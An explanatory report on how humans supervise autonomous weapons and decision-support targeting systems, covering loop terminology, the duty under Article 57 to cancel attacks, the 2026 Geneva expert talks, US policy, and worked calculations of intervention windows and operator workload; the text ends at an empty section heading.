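# Supervising autonomous military systems: monitoring as human control, and who answers for the decisions

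## What it means to supervise an autonomous military system

An autonomous weapon system, once activated by a person, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention in those steps. Navies have had such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Armed forces now also use software that finds and ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. In both cases someone usually watches and should be able to step in. Monitoring here means continuous observation of a system and its surroundings by someone able to change or stop what the system does. The surroundings, or operational environment, include everything that influences the system's behaviour or effects, including civilians, friendly and enemy forces, terrain, weather, jamming and communications.

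Governments have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated their call for specific bans and restrictions, warning that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In November the states that meet in Geneva under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons gave their experts two more years, and according to Anews they left open whether the result will be binding.

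### Three kinds of system

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, then dives into it. It targets air-defence radars, which it detects by their emissions. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and a "Fire and Forget" weapon. Bode and Watts (2023) point out in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that it is unclear whether any army has used it in an autonomous mode.

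A weapon like this is classed as autonomous because its user knows so little at launch. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains that the user of an anti-radar munition in autonomous mode does not know which radar it will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. The weapon need not be technically sophisticated, and even a landmine meets the definition in a rudimentary way, since whoever steps on it sets it off. A missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already chosen does not meet it, and ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes weapons whose autonomy covers only navigation or locking on.

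The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed American drone operated remotely. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, its basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and guides the weapons. A drone of this type may handle part of its own flying, but people still choose the target and when to fire.

Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or actions, but they don't fire weapons, and a person formally makes the decision. The best-known case is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the US military. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that US forces relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons for attacking them in the war that began in February 2026. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US forces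 struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the admiral in command said people always make the final decision to engage.

Both statements can be true, but neither shows how long anyone spent on a given strike. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, but many people work in parallel, and planners may have studied some of those targets long before.

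### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's role come from control engineering, where the loop is the cycle in which a machine senses, computes and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack after activation. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of this last category as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

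These labels describe how a weapon is used, so several can apply to the same weapon. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises a close relative of the Harpy that can fly for up to nine hours, with a "human-in-the-loop" who can abort the attack. IAI's catalogue also lists a smaller munition that can operate either with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously. The mode can also change during a fight. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track.

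People who refer to a human "in the loop" may also mean different loops. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US policy on autonomy in weapons, would like to drop the loop vocabulary altogether. He describes a missile with an AI seeker in airspace where radio links fail. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, and after that nobody can call it back. A human is in the operational loop but not the tactical one, and an official who promises "a human in the loop" could mean either. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* makes the same criticism. So does an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, even though it defends "meaningful human control", a phrase that Washington has consistently opposed.

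Even with the loop specified, the label gives the person's place in the sequence without showing whether they can do anything useful there. According to the ICRC's 2019 study, on-the-loop supervision works only if the operator has continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to override the system and a mechanism for doing so, such as a permanent radio link or physical controls. Boardman and Butcher's list for a NATO working group, reproduced in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), adds that the person must be free to choose and able to predict what the system will do. Air-defence crews have had screens and off switches, but their systems have still shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

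Keeping a human "in the loop" is not automatically the safer arrangement, because someone who approves every target on a screen, with no independent view of it, mostly adds a delay. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found that most existing types are advertised as in-the-loop weapons, but they argue that sensor-based targeting may still make control over specific strikes "more nominal than meaningful". They worked from public material and say that gaps in it limit what anyone can conclude about the quality of control, so this is a well-founded worry more than a measurement. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, points out that a user can have a kill-switch and never touch it. He wants the test to be whether the person was present, attentive and deliberating.

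Not everyone accepts that someone has to be watching. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use systems that select and engage targets with no human input or oversight at the time. Horowitz's missile is one such system. If this view is right, much of the control must come from what people do before launch.

### Eight munitions near a town

The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real weapon or operation. A unit launches eight loitering munitions against air-defence radars near a town. Each munition can circle for two hours and has a seeker that recognises the radars' emissions and a camera that sends back pictures. Depending on its setting, it either attacks when it finds a match or waits for approval. One operator at a ground station has a radio link to all eight. The search area is 15 kilometres by 10, and the town,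 which has 20,000 people, lies just beyond its southern edge. The radars are mounted on trucks and can move.

### Control before, during and after use

Long before the launch, engineers decided which emissions count as a match, and testers decided how much evidence was enough to trust the seeker. Later the commander set the area, the two-hour window and the number of munitions. These decisions are all control before use. If somebody put the wrong signal in the seeker's library, they did so months before the operator started monitoring.

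Public argument after a bad strike tends to overlook the decisions made before the weapon was used. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* imagines an attack that kills six noncombatants, after which everyone asks whether the operator had control. The essay calls that the wrong question because it ignores the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for that environment.

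The user of an autonomous weapon cannot know which object will trigger a strike. The ICRC's 2026 paper therefore holds that the user must judge in advance every strike that could occur over the whole area and period of activity, taking into account any change that a person could reasonably foresee. Nobody can do that without limits on area and time, but it is at least conceivable for 150 square kilometres and two hours, if the user has a decent map of who lives and drives there.

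During use, the operator controls the system by monitoring it and intervening when necessary. The operator might see an ambulance pull up beside a radar and abort a munition's dive, or notice that another munition has drifted south and turn it round. The ICRC notes that interrupting an autonomous system can be more dangerous than waiting, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. A munition that aborts its attack also still carries a warhead and needs somewhere to go.

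Review after use means comparing what the munitions hit with what the unit expected, finding out why the two differ, and changing the seeker's library, the training or the orders. This does not help people already hurt, but without it the unit repeats the same mistakes on the next mission.

Control before use can make up, to some extent, for weak control during use. A commander who expects jamming can restrict the weapon to a smaller area, shorten its flight or keep it further from towns. Horowitz and the ICRC disagree about how far this goes. Horowitz would accept a weapon that nobody can recall, provided that it has passed its tests and reviews and an accountable person has authorised its use. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor autonomous weapons, intervene and deactivate them in time. Where a design rules this out, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself. Current practice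 is fairly close to the ICRC's position, since by its account humans supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time.

### The people and what they answer for

The operator is the person who activates, directs or supervises the system during use. Teammates are the other people in the same crew, cell or formation whose information or actions shape the decision, such as sensor operators, intelligence analysts, legal advisers and the crews of accompanying aircraft or ships. On a Reaper, for example, a mission coordinator joins the basic crew of two when required, according to the 919th Special Operations Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper*. The commander is the person with legal authority over the force who orders or permits the system's use and sets its limits.

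In the example, an analyst supplies the list of radars and their last known positions. A legal adviser comments on the plan, the commander approves it and draws the boundaries, and the operator launches and watches.

In everyday speech, people mix up four terms that describe the powers and obligations of those involved. Authority is the recognised power to start, alter, approve or stop an action. Responsibility is the duty to do a particular job properly, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its legal, disciplinary or professional consequences. Liability is narrower. It covers what the law makes someone answer for through punishment or compensation, and it has its own legal tests.

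Responsibility, authority, accountability and criminal liability often do not fall on the same person. The analyst is responsible for keeping the list current but has no authority to launch anything. If the list was a day old and a munition struck the wrong vehicle, the analyst would have to explain the error, even though somebody else started the attack and there may have been no crime. It would be worse to make an operator responsible for watching all eight munitions but require the commander's permission to abort, because the operator would have to account for strikes that he or she had no power to stop.

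Engineers and armed forces increasingly call AI systems teammates. The National Academies' study defends the metaphor because it draws designers' attention to how people and machines coordinate and back each other up. The study also discusses an objection from Ben Shneiderman, who prefers the term "supertools" because users may expect more from a "teammate" than any machine can deliver. The study rejects any inference that a machine on the team has the same responsibilities or authority as a person.

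A munition can't be held accountable, because it has no career, liberty or money to lose and can't be called before a board to justify itself. Its log may record which signal matched which entry in the library, but a person still has to explain why it was reasonable to rely on that match. The legal position, according to ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, is that humans, not machines, remain responsible for decisions on the use of force. Describing the machine in friendly terms risks creating what the ICRC's 2019 study calls the moral buffer, in which an operator shifts responsibility onto the machine as though it were a legitimate authority.

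### Three principles for any attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to all three kinds of system. Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, and must spare civilians, civilian objects and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Under the principle of precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

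For the eight munitions, distinction is easier to assess than proportionality. A military radar is a military object by its nature and will still be one in two hours. The ICRC contrasts it with a civilian vehicle that soldiers have borrowed, which is a lawful target only while they are using it. Proportionality is much less stable. A strike on a radar truck may be proportionate in an open field but not beside a block of flats, and the truck can drive from one to the other while the munition circles. The military advantage changes too, because destroying the last working radar may be worth more, or less, than destroying the first.

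The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch, which is why monitoring matters legally. The duty also affects the choice of weapon. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require a commander to choose a munition whose dive the operator can abort over one that nobody can stop, if using it is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians.

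## What law and military policy require of the people in charge

No treaty mentions the person who supervises an autonomous weapon. But the law of armed conflict has a rule about stopping attacks that have gone wrong, and most of the legal argument for watching a weapon after launch is based on that rule. National policies contain further demands, as does a non-binding text that government experts agreed on in Geneva in September 2026.

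### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out what people who plan or decide on an attack must check beforehand. Paragraph 2(b) also requires someone to call off or halt an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military one, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

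The paragraph doesn't specify who must do this. The natural reading is that it binds anyone with the power to stop the attack, including the operator at a ground station.

Taken alone, the phrase "becomes apparent" would let an armed force avoid the duty to cancel or suspend an attack by switching off its cameras, because nothing becomes apparent to a person who isn't looking. The article's first paragraph closes that loophole by requiring constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and it is hard to see how a unit that ignores a working video feed is taking constant care. The ICRC's study of customary law describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, so a force doesn't breach it by failing to recall an artillery shell it has already fired.

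A supervisor has to monitor a weapon's surroundings even when the weapon is working perfectly. In the earlier example of the eight munitions near the town, one of them matches a radar's emissions seventy minutes after launch and turns towards it. The match is correct and the radar is a lawful target, but the truck carrying it has stopped behind a coach full of passengers. The munition's readings are all normal, so an operator who watches only those will let the attack run. Seeing the coach on the camera would give the operator reason to suspend the attack.

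The operator may not be able to decide alone, because whether the harm would be excessive depends partly on the radar's military value, which the commander knows more about. The operator therefore needs either to be able to reach the commander before the munition dives or to have an instruction from the commander in advance, such as to hold off whenever civilians are in view.

After such a strike, a supervisor should be able to show what information was arriving about the target and the people near it, who was monitoring that information, and how an order to stop would have reached the munition in time. If the attack went ahead anyway, the supervisor also needs to explain why the harm seemed acceptable given what he or she knew at the time.

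The same duty applies when software has only recommended the target. A person approves a strike from a ranked list, and the missile may arrive twenty minutes later. If everyone has moved on to the next target by then, nobody will notice any change in the first.

The United States, Israel and Türkiye never joined the protocol, so Article 57 does not bind them as a treaty obligation. The ICRC regards the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as customary law, which would bind them anyway.

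### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on what diplomats call "elements of an instrument". The group works by consensus, so any state can block a sentence. Its report is dated Friday 4 September, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended early on Saturday, after the chair proposed stopping the clock.

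The report creates no legal obligations, but it is the most detailed description of human control that the United States, Russia, China and the states that want a treaty have all accepted.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), an earlier draft dated 18 December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning human involvement that varies with the weapon and the situation. It also listed measures for achieving this. The table compares that draft with what delegates and campaigners reported about the text in its last days.

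| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Weapons operate under a responsible chain of command and control, and a human assesses the legal obligations with due regard for ethics | Peru found the chain-of-command wording in the revised draft of 3 September; the adopted text drops the reference to ethics |
| Area and duration | States limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Limits on scale were still under discussion in the final week; the ICRC asked the group to restore the number of engagements and a restriction to objects that are military by nature |
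| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself | Human Rights Watch found a deactivation measure in the draft on 1 September and does not list it among the final cuts |
| Changes to the mission | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Türkiye commented on a paragraph about this hours before adoption |
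| Automation bias | States prevent and mitigate it as much as possible | Peru found this in the revised draft of 3 September |
| Accountability | Nobody can transfer it to a machine; states ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents | The chair lists responsibility and accountability among the adopted elements |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The provision had gone by 3 September |

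Much of the evidence in the right-hand column comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial, machine-made transcripts. They suggest that most of the practical measures survived in some form, but they can't establish the exact wording. Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that "important paragraphs" had gone, without saying which. The document to consult for the precise terms is CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as the final report.

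Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped references to design and development and to ethical considerations, along with all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It says the final version also narrowed the applicable law from all international law to IHL. The chair describes the scope as the international law "applicable in armed conflict", which sounds a little wider. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

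For a supervisor, the most serious cut appears to be the requirement that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without it, a state can train its operators thoroughly on a machine whose behaviour nobody can foresee. The December draft had asked states to make sure that people understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations, and by July the text had added this requirement for the weapon itself. Britain told the meeting that "traceable" means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind a system's output. Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement.

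The damage may be limited, though. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the adopted risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The December and July drafts also prohibited using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and Peru welcomed the prohibitions still in the text on 3 September.

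### Control with or without a human

The wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to United Nations transcripts, Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase might lead some readers to infer "a form of ongoing human control". Israel holds that people can exercise judgement through a system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it.

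Britain supported the new order for a different reason. It said that human control is only one of several kinds of control a lawful attack may require. On its reading of Article 57, people judge the expected effects and military advantage, then put those judgements into practice through measures of control. A software boundary that stops the eight munitions from flying south would be such a measure, provided a person chose it for a good reason.

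That is sensible up to a point, but a boundary can't detect the coach. In its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Bangladesh worried that a reference to "indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or procedural.

Delegates also disagreed about whether all the measures are required or states may choose among them. The ICRC said that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada said that they should depend on context and are not cumulative obligations. If Canada is right, a state could rely on a small search area and a short flight and omit any means of recall. The December draft was closer to Canada's position, since it said that states "should" ensure control through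 the measures it listed.

The definition of an autonomous weapon affects who needs supervising. Before adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group that the attackers have chosen. If the unit sends its munitions against any radar of a certain type, the machine selects among them and the definition applies. If staff have identified one formation and the munitions can attack nothing else, the definition may not apply, though Article 57 covers both attacks.

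Decision-support systems fall outside the text altogether.

### The Review Conference

The CCW's parties met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. They finished at about 4:45 on Saturday morning, after Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

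Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the experts' new mandate is to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The experts will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have. According to Anews, the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed to 163 states that had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

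Until at least late 2028, the people who supervise these weapons will probably answer to existing IHL and their own government's policy. National policy therefore matters more than the attention given to the talks in Geneva might suggest.

### American and allied policy

The main American document is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or obtain further input from the operator.

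What counts as appropriate depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone system under heavy attack, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. The essay adds that the directive requires realistic testing and legal review. It also interprets the standard to mean that commanders and operators must remain able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary.

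That last interpretation is probably too generous. The standard concerns judgement over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch. Horowitz accepts a missile that nobody can call back. An American supervisor therefore can't assume that the policy guarantees a way to stop a weapon after launch.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The deadline fell in September, so anyone relying on the directive's 2023 wording would need to check whether it is still current.

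Bloomberg also reviewed a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to hit. The Pentagon approved the revision in April without announcing it. A new chapter envisions a move from current practice, in which a human in the loop initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

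This passage doesn't authorise AI to start attacks today. It is in a chapter about the future, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. Still, it points fairly clearly towards allowing such attacks, and how much control people would keep depends on what "monitoring" means. It could mean that a person sees each proposed action with time to stop it, which would be a change from human in the loop to human on the loop, or only that a person sees a list of actions already under way, which would be record-keeping. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions, but Bloomberg reports that it doesn't supply them.

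The gap matters because Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but much of the AI now in use helps people choose targets. Software such as Maven falls more naturally under the targeting doctrine.

The same issue led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks. Anthropic had insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon refused additional contractual restrictions and demanded access for "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

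American allies stated their own requirements in the Geneva talks. In United Nations transcripts from the final week, Britain asked for guidance and training for everyone in the responsible chain of command, particularly the people operating the weapons. It also wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who decide on its development and use. Australia supported realistic simulations, saying they give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement. Neither country asked for continuous control. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which such weapons have reportedly been used, took a harder line than Britain on bias. It argued that measures against bias are among the precautions IHL requires, so the text should say "must".

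### The case for leaving control to states

Russia, the United States and Türkiye hold that existing law is enough. Russia told the Review Conference's preparatory committee that human control is an important means of complying with IHL, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods". Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war.

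The United States makes a more developed argument that IHL already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions, that people already remain responsible, and that a fixed standard of control would add a term that states interpret differently. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was new and not a requirement of IHL. It wanted the group to spell out what the law requires and the specific measures that help people comply. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

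In the best example, which came from Singapore, missiles are seconds from a ship or base and a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully. A rule requiring such intervention would either ban the defence or produce an operator who pretends to supervise it. The people on the ship also have a claim to protection, so it would be a bad rule if it left them undefended to preserve human intervention.

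I find this argument persuasive against a single standard for every weapon, but the other side is not quite asking for one. The ICRC points out that the disputed measures set no maximum area or duration. A state could therefore choose one limit for a ship's gun and another for a munition that flies for two hours.

Russia's position also gives outsiders little basis for saying that a supervisor fell short, because each state would both choose the form of control and judge whether it was sufficient. The American version at least has a published directive that people can compare conduct with. But the Lieber Institute essay, though broadly sympathetic to Washington, concedes that a flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for high-risk functions. It cites reports of hurried approvals of AI-generated targets in Gaza.

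### The case for binding limits

Some targets are much harder to judge in advance than others, so the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects keep their military status, unlike a civilian vehicle borrowed for military use.

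People can change status faster than other targets. A soldier can surrender or be wounded after a sensor identifies him but before the weapon strikes. The ICRC says it can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violations. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

These limits would make supervision easier. An operator who knows that the weapon can attack only radars has fewer possible mistakes to look for. An investigator can check whether the weapon's target library contained anything else, which is much easier than checking whether a level of human judgement was "appropriate".

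Austria fears that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" will undermine the law, which is a real danger for forces that fight together. If one ally requires a means of recall and another doesn't, the crews may not know which rule applies to a shared weapon. Timing also matters, because armed forces rarely give up equipment they have bought and trained with. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn urges states to open negotiations before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice.

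The states with the most advanced weapons can stay out of any treaty, and the consensus rule also lets them weaken its text before deciding whether to join. The September cuts are evidence of that. A treaty might still shape what allied forces buy and how they operate together, but it wouldn't by itself give an American or Russian operator a way to stop an autonomous system.

### Does the law require continuous human control?

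Hours before the experts adopted their report, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be taken to require "constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. Israel and Singapore made much the same point. This interpretation should be examined because armed forces could use it to justify not monitoring weapons at all.

Taken literally, the claim is correct. The ICRC agreed, telling the meeting that IHL obligations "do not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon system itself". In its view, the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Switzerland, Ireland and France had said similar things that morning. So even the most cautious participants in the debate do not claim that somebody must steer the weapon or approve each movement.

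Türkiye's statement denies that constant direct control is required, but that doesn't mean nobody needs to watch. Article 57 imposes a duty to stop an attack when certain facts become apparent. A person can meet that duty without touching the controls for two hours, provided he or she is paying attention and can act if the coach appears.

Singapore opposed wording that would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore was right that this is too much to require for a gun shooting down missiles, but a unit using a munition that circles for two hours with a camera and a radio link already has that capacity. Adding "where feasible" would have met the objection and kept the requirement for slower weapons. The ICRC made a related point, that the measures on scale and deactivation require users to be able to do certain things,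 not necessarily to do them.

Suppose jamming cuts the link to all eight munitions half an hour after launch. The operator can no longer see the trucks or stop a dive, and is not at fault for that under Article 57. But if jamming was foreseeable, the commander had to judge before launch whether the attack would stay lawful for the remaining ninety minutes with nobody watching and the radars moving. If it would not, the commander needed tighter limits or a munition that disarms itself when it loses contact.

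The law therefore requires people to take continuous care over the weapon's effects, though they don't have to control it continuously. If a crew can watch the weapon and intervene, failing to do so is difficult to defend. Unless the crew can do this, the commander has to be able to show that the limits set before launch were strict enough to control the weapon's effects without human intervention.

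## Deciding whether live supervision is possible

A commander can work out before launch whether the crew will be able to stop an attack that goes wrong. The ICRC's three conditions for on-the-loop supervision (awareness, time and a working means to intervene) all have to hold at the moment of the error, because an operator who sees the error can't stop the attack without a working radio. A unit attacking near a town also has to choose empty ground before launch where an aborted munition can come down.

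### Counting the seconds

The intervention window runs from the first visible sign of an error to the last moment when someone can still stop the action. In the earlier example, a munition dives at a radar truck behind a coach full of passengers. Suppose the dive lasts 20 seconds, the camera shows the coach from the start, and the munition is too low and fast to turn away in the last three seconds. The window is then 17 seconds, during which the video must reach the operator, the operator must respond, and the command must reach the munition.

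| Step | Seconds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 2 | 2 |
| The operator notices the coach | 4 | 6 |
| The operator works out what it means for the attack | 5 | 11 |
| The operator decides to abort | 3 | 14 |
| The command reaches the munition | 1 | 15 |

The operator can save the coach with two seconds to spare, so live supervision passes the test, though only just.

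Now suppose the operator needs the commander's consent to abort, and getting it takes ten seconds. The total rises to 25 seconds, so the abort command arrives five seconds after the munition has hit, even though nobody was slow. The commander can prevent this delay by giving consent before launch, so that the operator can abort alone.

The operator also cannot deal with two simultaneous dives in time. Noticing, diagnosing and deciding take 12 seconds of the operator's attention, so the second munition waits 12 seconds, bringing its total to 27 seconds. A single dive leaves only two seconds to spare, so the operator can deal with both munitions only if their dives begin at least ten seconds apart. If all eight dive at random moments over two hours, there is about a 7.5% chance that at least two will start less than ten seconds apart. The real chance is probably higher, since an air-defence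 unit that detects one intruder may well switch on several radars at once.

The two spare seconds are also less safe than they look, because the table gives typical times. If noticing takes seven seconds instead of four, the abort is a second late. Noticing is the hardest step to predict. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) puts the delay between the start of a problem and the operator's recognising it at anywhere from seconds to minutes. A commander should therefore use the slow times, rather than the average, from realistic exercises with a crew that has already been on shift for some hours. An operator who is fast enough on average will still be too slow in many individual cases.

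Designers can lengthen the window. The ICRC suggests safeguards that always alert the operator before the system attacks, with enough time to act. If a munition alerts the operator to each match and circles for another 20 seconds before diving, with the truck and the coach already on camera, the window grows to 37 seconds. That is enough for the commander's consent or for a second simultaneous dive, but not for both, which take 47 seconds because the operator now spends 22 seconds on the first munition. The delay also gives the radar 20 more seconds to switch off or drive away.

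The unit could also set the munitions to wait for approval. A slow operator would then delay an attack rather than fail to stop one, and a munition that can circle for two hours usually has time to wait. But the coach may pull up after the operator has approved the dive, so the crew still needs a way to abort.

The same calculation applies to a strike that software has only recommended. If a missile has a long flight and can receive new instructions on the way, there may be plenty of time to intervene, provided someone is still watching the target.

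### How many weapons one person can supervise

Researchers in robotics have a measure for the number of machines that one person can run at once, known as fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then

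fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each munition can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's time, perhaps to correct its search pattern. While the first munition runs unattended, the operator can attend to four others for 15 seconds each, then return to the first when its 60 seconds are up. One operator can therefore supervise 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 munitions.

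This formula assumes that munitions need attention one at a time and that the operator notices each need immediately. Cummings and Mitchell corrected it by adding waiting time to interaction time. Vehicles wait when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't realised that anything is wrong. If a munition waits 15 seconds on average, fan-out becomes 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3.

They also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each munition takes 15 seconds out of every 75, so five would occupy the operator completely and four would take up 80% of the time. The most an operator could supervise without exceeding 70% is three, which would take up 60%.

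Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction in a simulation close to the example here. The operator supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences, replanned routes after unexpected events, and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Once the researchers counted waiting time, their estimates of how many aircraft one person could handle fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. They also tested a highly automated arrangement in which the operator steps in only for exceptions, which is roughly what "on the loop" means. The estimate still fell by 36%, even though this arrangement should have removed most of the queuing. More automation therefore frees less of the operator's attention than one might expect.

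They call the corrected figure an upper limit, not a prediction. Other simulations they cite found that one person could control between one and twelve aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were. Olsen and Goodrich had already pointed out that interaction time grows as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing. They also noted that making a robot slower increases its neglect time, which raises the fan-out but has no other benefit.

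A more serious problem for weapons is that fan-out measures how often a machine needs help to do its job. A munition diving at a radar behind a coach is doing its job, and its performance never drops below the threshold, so by the formula the operator could go on neglecting it. Fan-out is also based on averages, while the intervention window concerns the worst few seconds of the mission. A crew that exceeds its fan-out is almost certainly overstretched, but staying within it doesn't show that anyone could stop a particular strike.

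On the corrected figure, the eight munitions need three operators. If the dives come at random, splitting the munitions three, three and two would also cut the chance that one operator faces two dives less than ten seconds apart, from about 7.5% to about 2%. Programming the munitions to dive one at a time would be cheaper and would remove the problem, but the radars attacked later would get some warning.

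*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, gives a much more cautious formula. It comes from Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's work on safe human–robot ratios, and it requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. Eight munitions with one payload each would need 17 people. No army will buy expendable munitions that need that many people, and so many are probably unnecessary. But it is harder to dismiss the reasoning behind the formula, which is that one person cannot effectively monitor the targets, the surroundings and the condition of the machine all at once. A second person who watches only the roads into the area might do more to protect the people in the coach than another operator who shares all the monitoring tasks.

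### What the trials have shown

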